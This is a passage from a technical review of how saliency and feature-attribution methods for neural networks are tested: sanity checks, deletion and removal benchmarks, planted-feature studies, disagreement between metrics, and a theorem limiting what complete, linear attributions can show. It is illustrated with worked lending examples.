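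Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure change. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM in one window is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the maps, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two maps, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If a program ignored the model and drew fresh random pixels each time, the covariance and this factor would both be about zero, so the program would pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

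Binder and colleagues also argue that a partly randomised network keeps more of its behaviour than the tests assume:

- If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either. A faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.
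- Units that were strongly active before randomisation will probably still contribute most afterwards. Take two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. By their theorem, the probability that random weights make the weaker group contribute as much as a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3%.

The researchers also found that two tests disagreed. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the test with random weights, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction fell. Five of the six authors had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in defending it, but anyone can check their argument about noise from the formula. The blurring result is weaker evidence because it comes from altered images.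 The next section covers such tests.

### Using the tests now

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the randomisation test only to detect an effect, not to rank methods that pass. A score of 0.1 is no better than one of 0.3 if the difference could be noise.

Passing this check shows only that the map depends on the model or on chance, and the map may still highlight the wrong features. A failure is more informative if the model's output has changed and a correct map would have looked different. In that case, the method can't help debug the layers it ignores, but it might still be useful for questions about only the early layers, such as which local textures the network detects.

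Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs, which they first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The "smooth" version averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before it compares them, which reduces the influence of noise. The "efficient" version doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

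$$\frac{\xi(e_{\text{random}}) - \xi(e_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(e_{\text{trained}})}$$

Here $e$ is the map and $\xi$ its complexity, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) calculates as the entropy of a histogram. If the entropy rises from 4 bits to 5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise is about as complex before randomisation as after, so it scores about zero and loses its advantage. This version also needs only one randomised network, and *REPEAT* (2024) uses it because the original test takes so much computing time.

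The repaired tests don't suit every method. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM scored zero or nearly zero on the original, smooth and efficient tests at every level of model accuracy. The paper concludes that these tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM, so these scores shouldn't count as evidence for or against the method.

A user can avoid most of the known problems by testing on pictures with several objects, keeping the signs of the attributions, and randomizing layers starting from the first as well as from the last. Binder and colleagues suggest that starting from the first layer may be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise survive. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in both directions, and the structure in its maps disappeared after just one layer was randomized.

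It also helps to request an explanation for a different class without changing the network. The objections about randomised networks don't apply to this check. But *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* warns that when a picture contains several labelled classes and one dominates the explanations, the maps for two other classes can be very similar.

### Changes that should not matter

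An explanation should also stay the same when a change to the input doesn't affect the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) call this property input invariance. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, they add a constant to all the inputs in a way that has no effect on the model, and find that many methods then give misleading attributions.

The lender who adds the two ratings can run into this problem. An applicant with 2 for income and 6 for history scores 8. Suppose a credit bureau renumbers its income ratings to start at 10 instead of 0. Her income rating becomes 12, but the lender subtracts 10 inside the model, so every applicant keeps the same score.

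| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 6) | (12, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 6) | (12, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved to (10, 0) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |

The renumbering reverses the ranking in the second and third rows, although the lender treats every applicant the same as before. Integrated Gradients changes its ranking because its baseline is still an income rating of 0, which used to mean the lowest income but now describes an applicant who can't exist. The calculation is still correct for that comparison, but the comparison isn't useful. A user can prevent this by moving the baseline along with the data. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, so its result depends on where the scale starts.

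A slight change to the input can also produce a very different explanation, even when the predicted class stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows this for gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and even random changes can affect the importance scores. In the examples that *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes, the change to the picture was invisible, but the map moved to areas that no person would consider relevant.

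*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* explains this with the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the network switches from one class to another. Photographs often lie close to it. If the boundary is curved, a small step along it leaves the class unchanged but changes the direction of the gradient, because the boundary runs in a different direction there. On 1,000 small photographs, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* found that the direction in which the explanation changes fastest is largely at right angles to the one in which the prediction changes fastest. In a very simple network, the two directions coincide, so any change to the image that alters the explanation also alters the prediction.

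These results concern accidental changes and altered inputs, but people can also build models to show misleading explanations on purpose.

### When the model itself is unstable

A map that changes sharply after a tiny change in the input may accurately describe a model whose dependence on its inputs changes just as sharply. For example, the lender's other model takes the smaller of the two ratings. An applicant with 4.00 for income and 4.01 for history scores 4, and so does one with 4.01 for income and 4.00 for history, but income determines the first score and history determines the second.

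| Method | Applicant with (4.00, 4.01) | Applicant with (4.01, 4.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| SmoothGrad, noise width 1 | about (0.5, 0.5) | about (0.5, 0.5) |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The gradient reverses completely, which is correct because a slightly higher income would raise the first applicant's score but not the second's. A method meant to report this slope would be wrong about at least one applicant if it gave both the same answer. SHAP is perfectly stable here, but it doesn't show either applicant which rating to improve. A later section covers a proof that explanations can't always be both stable and useful for recourse.

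This defence works only if the user cares about very small changes. Binder and colleagues describe the gradient of a deep network as highly variable and largely unrelated to the prediction. Such a gradient can be exactly right at one point and still be almost no guide to the effect of a change that a person could make or see. The first applicant's gradient gives her history no weight, yet her score would fall if her history rating dropped by more than a hundredth of a point. If both applicants improved their two ratings by a full point, their scores would rise equally, so SmoothGrad's even split is a better summary at that scale.

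To find out whether the model or the explanation method is unstable, the user can change the inputs and run the model again. If raising the income rating by 0.01 changes the first score but not the second, the model caused the reversal. The lender should then tell the applicants that their ratings are practically tied, instead of giving one "income" and the other "history" as the reason. If the explanations differ but the model responds to the same changes in the same way, the difference comes from the method or its settings.

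## Checking that an explanation finds the features the model uses

Nobody has a list of the features a deep network used, so we can't check whether an explanation highlights the right ones by comparing it with such a list. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we had the list, we would not need the explanation.

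Experts can't confirm which features a model uses. A radiologist can mark the tumour, but the network may have used the hospital's watermark, in which case a map that matches her marking is wrong about the network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, say that such agreement supports only the plausibility of an explanation, not its faithfulness. Researchers therefore either remove the highlighted features and watch the output, or alter a dataset so that the model has to use a feature they chose.

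### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly, so a low curve is better. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a high curve is better.

Suppose the lender now adds a savings rating to the smaller of the income and history ratings. An applicant rated 4 for income, 5 for history and 3 for savings scores 7. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (4, 0, 3) and ranks income first, while SHAP gives (2, 2, 3) and ranks savings first.

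| Features removed or restored | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Integrated Gradients order | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, SHAP order | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion, Integrated Gradients order | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Insertion, SHAP order | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Integrated Gradients does better on the deletion test, because removing the income rating lowers the model's output by 4 points, while removing the savings rating lowers it by only 3. SHAP does better on the insertion test, because adding savings alone raises the output by 3 points, while adding income has no effect until history is also present.

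Deletion can also miss a feature the model uses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose output stays the same as long as either of two features is present. Removing one leaves the output unchanged, so the test rates whichever feature is removed first as useless.

On images, the bigger problem is what to put in place of the removed pixels. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. A drop in a deletion curve can therefore reflect both the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures and the loss of important pixels.

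They also built a dataset with 16 features, of which only four carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still dropped quickly, as it would have with a good ranking.

### Removing features and retraining

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researchers computed an explanation for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They did this five times for each setting, on three datasets of photographs. They rated an explanation method higher the more accuracy fell. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

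These are the accuracies, in percent, after removal of 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
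| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Networks trained on images without the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest did almost as well as networks trained on whole images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than chance at finding the pixels that networks use. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients on noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

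The paper states that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random at every level of removal. This is slightly too strong, because Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking (58.5% against 60.1%) when 10% of pixels were removed from the bird pictures. The ranking rule also hurt these methods, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which put pixels with strong evidence against the class last. Squaring the scores, so that only their size affected the ranking, was enough to put all three methods slightly ahead of random.

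Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so ROAR also gives higher scores to maps that remove whole regions. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs did not drop for Integrated Gradients until 70% of the pixels were removed, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse maps did well. After smoothing, the maps from the paper's own method scored about as well as Grad-CAM's.

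The main objection to ROAR is that retraining produces a different model. For the lender who records income from both payslips and tax returns but whose model uses only the payslips, a correct explanation assigns all the importance to the payslips. But if someone removes the payslips and retrains, the new model uses the tax returns and predicts just as well, so the correct explanation appears worthless under ROAR. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument with two abstract features.

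Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is not the one they explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, the pixels were either useless or redundant, and redundancy should show up as a sharp drop once the last copy is removed. This works for comparing methods over a dataset, but it doesn't help someone check a single prediction's explanation. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

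### When the gap gives away the answer

The pattern of removed pixels can also give the retrained network information about what was in the picture. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, the program blanks it out, and the new network can classify the picture by which side is blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

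In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how well a network could classify images from the masks alone. The masks record where pixels were removed but contain no colours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full pictures.

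Their analysis splits the test result into parts. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered picture has been seen, and it cancels the second only if the mask is hard to make out in that picture. When all removed pixels have the same colour, the mask is easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information leaks into the result almost in full.

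A random mask gives no information about the class. This may partly explain why ordinary methods did worse than random rankings in ROAR, but it can't be the only reason, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, including their outlines, and still did extremely well.

Rong and colleagues' correction, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps left by removed pixels hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for adjacent pixels and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Since neighbours may be missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods in two ways, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first.

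| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| most and least important first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| with and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two orders of removal gave unrelated rankings of the explanation methods. With ROAD's filling, the two rankings mostly agreed and retraining the model hardly changed the result. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

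The correction also changes which method ranks first. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four variants if the fixed colour replaced them, and first if ROAD's filling did. Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right. ROAD's filling also depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, so it doesn't carry over to tabular data such as loan applications, where values have no such neighbours.

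### Planting the answer

Zhou and colleagues avoid removal by making sure they know what the model uses. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and gave each picture one of two labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict the label. Then they altered every picture with the positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing its brightness or hue. A network can label new pictures correctly only by detecting the alteration.

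Of 100 networks, 70% reached more than 95% accuracy. For each of these, the researchers calculated the share of the total attribution that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. It should be close to 100%. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, but its success depended heavily on the kind of alteration. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the alteration, yet only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear rise.

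The methods also often did better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can learn to answer "negative" because an image has no watermark, and that absence is hard to show on a heat map.

The measure is strict. If a watermark covers 2% of a picture and gets half of the attribution, its pixels are on average 49 times as bright as the others. A user would spot the watermark at once, but the score is only 50%. SHAP's 69% is less impressive, because SHAP makes the altered region only about three times as bright as the rest.

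Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Since the labels were otherwise random, the network must have used these words to get over 97% right. But the words received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, which some people read as an explanation, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

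Earlier benchmarks did not use random labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and others paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those data and found that it could recognise the classes from either the animal or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), whose benchmark suggests that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that don't matter.

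Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining their real model, developers train another model that is sure to use a known, planted feature and check that their explanation method finds it. This tests the method only on the specially trained model, so it can't guarantee that an explanation of the real model is correct.

### Spurious features that nobody suspects

An engineer who receives a finished X-ray model doesn't know where to look, unlike the researcher in a planted-feature test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a model spurious if adding the feature to other images switched the prediction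 to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

Then they compared saliency maps by structural similarity, the measure that the randomisation tests also used. For the model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the spurious feature, the scores were:

| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
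|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: spurious model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged images: normal model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: spurious model's map and normal model's map | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, which helps someone who suspects the tag. But the second row shows that they also highlight it, somewhat less clearly, when the model's decisions hardly depend on it, so the highlighting isn't reliable evidence that the model uses the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

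The third row covers the engineer who suspects nothing and looks at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the engineer can't identify the spurious model from the maps. Only Guided Backpropagation's high score supports this directly. The other methods scored 0.2 to 0.4, which the paper's rule of thumb treats as weak similarity, so their maps did differ between the two models. But maps can differ between any two separately trained networks, and the engineer has only one model. Its maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

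*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal models, but reaches a more positive conclusion. It argues that some methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. However, a measurable difference between two sets of maps doesn't mean an engineer could look at one set and see what is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group saw SmoothGrad maps, a second saw only predictions, and a third saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A fourth saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user must name in advance. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious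 features.

Without the warning, no group rejected the spurious model. The median rating was 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, so the explanations only made people hesitate. Hesitating didn't always mean they had detected the problem, because the group that saw influential training images also gave the normal model a median of 3. With the warning, only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. The SmoothGrad group's median stayed at 3 even though its participants knew what to look for.

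### The tests disagree too

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared faithfulness metrics for explanations of single predictions on tabular data and found that the metrics don't agree. A user who relies on one metric to choose between conflicting explanations may therefore find that another metric favors a different explanation.

The applicant with 4 for income, 5 for history and 3 for savings shows how easily this happens. Another common kind of metric, besides deletion and insertion, removes sets of features and compares the fall in output for each set with the sum of that set's attributions. The comparison may use correlation or squared error.

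| Metric | Integrated Gradients (4, 0, 3) | SHAP (2, 2, 3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, average output (lower is better) | 2.5 | 2.75 | Integrated Gradients |
| Insertion, average output (higher is better) | 2.5 | 3.25 | SHAP |
| Correlation, one feature removed at a time | -0.28 | -1 | Integrated Gradients |
| Correlation, two features removed at a time | 0.28 | 1 | SHAP |
| Mean squared error, one feature removed at a time | 5.3 | 2.7 | SHAP |

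Changing the set size from one to two moves SHAP's correlation from the worst possible value to the best. The example is extreme because it has only three features, but a user could easily leave the set size at its default.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness metrics on explanations that language models wrote in words for a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

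One way to choose between metrics is to test the metrics themselves. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a score called diagnosticity, which measures how well a metric tells real explanations from random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored best. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency measures how little it falls when only those features are kept. Diagnosticity is useful as a minimum test, but it treats every explanation that isn't random as faithful, including a Guided Backpropagation map that mostly traces edges.

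### A case study in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much the details of a removal test matter on medical images. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches and uses attention to pass information between them, and tested explanations on 116 samples. Only 57% of the network's answers were correct, though it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest.

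They compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM. Two of the seven used only the network's attention weights, and the others used gradients, alone or combined with attention. The researchers removed patches in four ways. They painted them black or white, with values outside the range of the real scans, or gave them the lowest intensity in the image. Or they used attention masking, which leaves the pixels alone and makes the network ignore the patch. These are the areas under the deletion curve for the methods that explain a particular class, where lower is better:

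| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test is nearly useless with black patches, because the best method beats a random order by 0.009 and HiResCAM does worse than random. Black patches disrupt the network so much that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, the same random order does far less damage, and the best methods beat it by 0.176.

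In Poolpol and colleagues' experiments, the way the test replaces removed patches affects whether it can separate a good explanation from a random one, but has little effect on the ranking of methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two in all four columns, and they swap places by margins of at most 0.010, well within the 95% confidence intervals. The order of the other three barely changes. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed, which is a broader claim than their results support.

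Other choices also produced small reversals. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion, Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), and Gradient Attention Rollout led when only the first 30% of deletion steps counted (0.110 to 0.117). These intervals overlap too. The paper also reports two values for GMAR's deletion score with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, which is a reason for some caution about the small differences.

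Whether the explanation targeted a specific class had a larger effect. Attention weights aren't specific to a class, whereas Grad-CAM explains the class the user chooses. To compare them fairly, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score, where lower is better, then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 of the network's last-layer attention and close to the 0.512 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had therefore come from targeting a specific class. The class-specific map is still preferable for someone who wants to know why the network answered "malignant".

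In a malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' test scores differed widely. A doctor could not have told from these maps which methods did better. The study covers one task and one network, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that the ranking would hold for a stronger model.

### What to infer when two metrics favour different explanations

The easiest check is to score a random ranking with both metrics. If neither explanation clearly beats the random ranking on a metric, that metric can't help resolve the conflict, as with the black patches. A difference between the explanations that is smaller than the confidence interval is also no reason to prefer one.

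If both metrics remove features in the same order but replace them differently, the one whose altered inputs look more like the training data is more trustworthy. The random ranking also helps to compare them, because the faster the output falls when features are removed in random order, the more the metric is measuring damage to the input.

Two metrics that disagree can both be right if they test different claims. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight metrics and sort them by the claim each one tests: that the explanation's numbers predict changes in the output, that the output depends on the named features, or that the named features are enough to support the output. They argue that no metric is correct for every purpose and that the choice must depend on how people will use the explanation.

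Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. The official guidance doesn't prescribe a method, but its two examples compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. A lender who tests such a notice by setting ratings to zero is therefore making a comparison that neither the researchers nor the guidance suggested.

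Some questions can be answered without a metric, by changing the input and running the model again. A user who suspects the watermark can edit it out of the X-ray. The lender can change the applicant's ratings to find out which one she should improve. SHAP does best on three of the five tests above, but it gives her income and history equal credit, even though improving her history alone would not raise her score.

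## What no attribution method can guarantee

Suppose a lender's model has a single feature, a rating $x$, and the score is $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$. An applicant has a rating of 1, and the baseline is 0. The score is 0 at the baseline and -0.25 at her rating. A complete method's attributions must sum to this difference, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give the only feature -0.25. But the slope at 1 is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, and raising her rating to 1.1 raises the score to about -0.19. A loan officer who sees the negative attribution might well tell her, wrongly, that a higher rating would lower her score further.

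The calculation is correct, but the attribution gives only the net change. As the rating rises from 0, the score falls until the rating reaches 2/3 and then climbs again. In earlier sections, the conflicts gave the user a reason to check. Here the two methods agree, so the user has no such sign that the obvious reading of their answer is wrong.

### Testing a guess about the model

In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that each one-feature part of a model gets the attribution it would get alone. They start from the end-task, the concrete question the user wants the explanation to answer, and turn it into a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. "Near" means that feature $j$ stays within $\delta$ of $x_j$,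 where the user chooses $\delta$.

For recourse, the null hypothesis could be that the score falls as the feature rises, and the alternative that the score rises too. For a spurious feature, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when the feature changes, and the alternative is that it varies by a noticeable amount.

The user sees the attributions $\Phi(f)$ but not the model, and follows some rule $h$ that turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Reject if the attribution is positive" is one such rule, with probabilities of 0 and 1. Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

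$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

$H_0$ and $H_1$ are the sets of models for which the null and the alternative hypothesis hold, respectively. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the model on which the rule does worst. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For random guessing like this, the two add up to 1 at any rejection rate.

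The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and for every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule guarantees a better trade-off than random guessing does.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary ReLU networks does. Second, the baseline must at least sometimes lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Baselines such as an applicant with zero on every rating or a black image usually lie outside it.

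### Why the proof works

In this example, an applicant has an income rating of 5, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood is from 4 to 6. The table gives the scores of five possible models, each of which is linear between the ratings shown.

| Model | Score at 0 | at 4 | at 5 | at 6 | Near the applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | rises | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | falls | 3 |
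| C | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | rises | -7 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | constant | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | rises | 0 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, although near the applicant one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Models A, C and E are identical between 4 and 6 but get attributions of 3, -7 and 0 because they differ at the baseline.

The general proof uses the same freedom. It starts from the only attribution that the two properties allow for a sum of one-feature functions,

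$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline distribution. The first term depends only on the model's output at the input. The second also depends on what the model does far away. If the baseline falls in some distant region with probability $q$, then raising the function by $t$ throughout that region lowers the attribution by $qt$. A steep ramp outside the neighbourhood can join the raised part to the rest, and $t$ can be adjusted to allow for the ramp. Any local behaviour can therefore go with any attribution, even if $q$ is small. With $q = 0.1$, moving the attribution by 3 takes a change of about 30 in the distant region.

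So for any attribution $c$, there is one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and another that satisfies the alternative, and both get $c$. The rule must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $h(c)$ for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - h(c)$, the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis for the first model. Its sensitivity is at most $h(c)$, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis for the second, so specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1.

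Looking at the other features' attributions doesn't help, because both models can use the same functions of those features, in which case their full lists of attributions are identical. Running a second complete and linear method doesn't help either, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP would agree on every row of the table. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two methods that satisfy these axioms is therefore poor evidence that a guess about the model is right.

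### What this means for recourse and spurious features

An applicant should raise her income rating if she faces model A but not if she faces model B. She can't tell which model she faces from the attribution of 3, because under both models it means only that her score is 3 points higher than it would be with a rating of zero.

Models D and E show the two possible mistakes in checking for spurious features. In model D, income gets a large attribution although changing it between 4 and 6 has no effect. If the feature were a pixel in an X-ray's watermark, an engineer could wrongly suspect the watermark. In model E, income gets an attribution of zero although every change in that range matters, so the engineer could wrongly clear the watermark.

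The attribution is still of some use here. If a model never uses a feature, at any value, Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both give that feature zero. (*Feature Attribution from First Principles* calls this axiom sensitivity, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.) A non-zero attribution, if the program computed it accurately, proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere, as model D does between 0 and 4. The theorem concerns the narrower question of whether the model responds near this input. A zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because a feature that matters can also get zero.

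The second assumption also suggests a solution. If the engineer wants to know what happens when the watermark's pixels turn black, a black baseline makes the comparison she cares about and falls within the range of her question. Similarly, in the opening example, a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0 gives the applicant's rating an attribution of $f(1) - f(0.9) = 0.0425$, which has the right sign. But the attribution is then just the difference between two outputs, which the user could get by running the model twice.

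### Experiments on trained networks

The models in the proof were constructed for it, and a network trained on real data might not behave like them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks to high accuracy on real tables and photographs, repeating the training many times. They computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for various features of each network, then determined the right answers from the networks themselves. For the recourse task, they checked whether the output increased or decreased with the feature, and for the spurious-feature task, whether the output varied with the feature at all.

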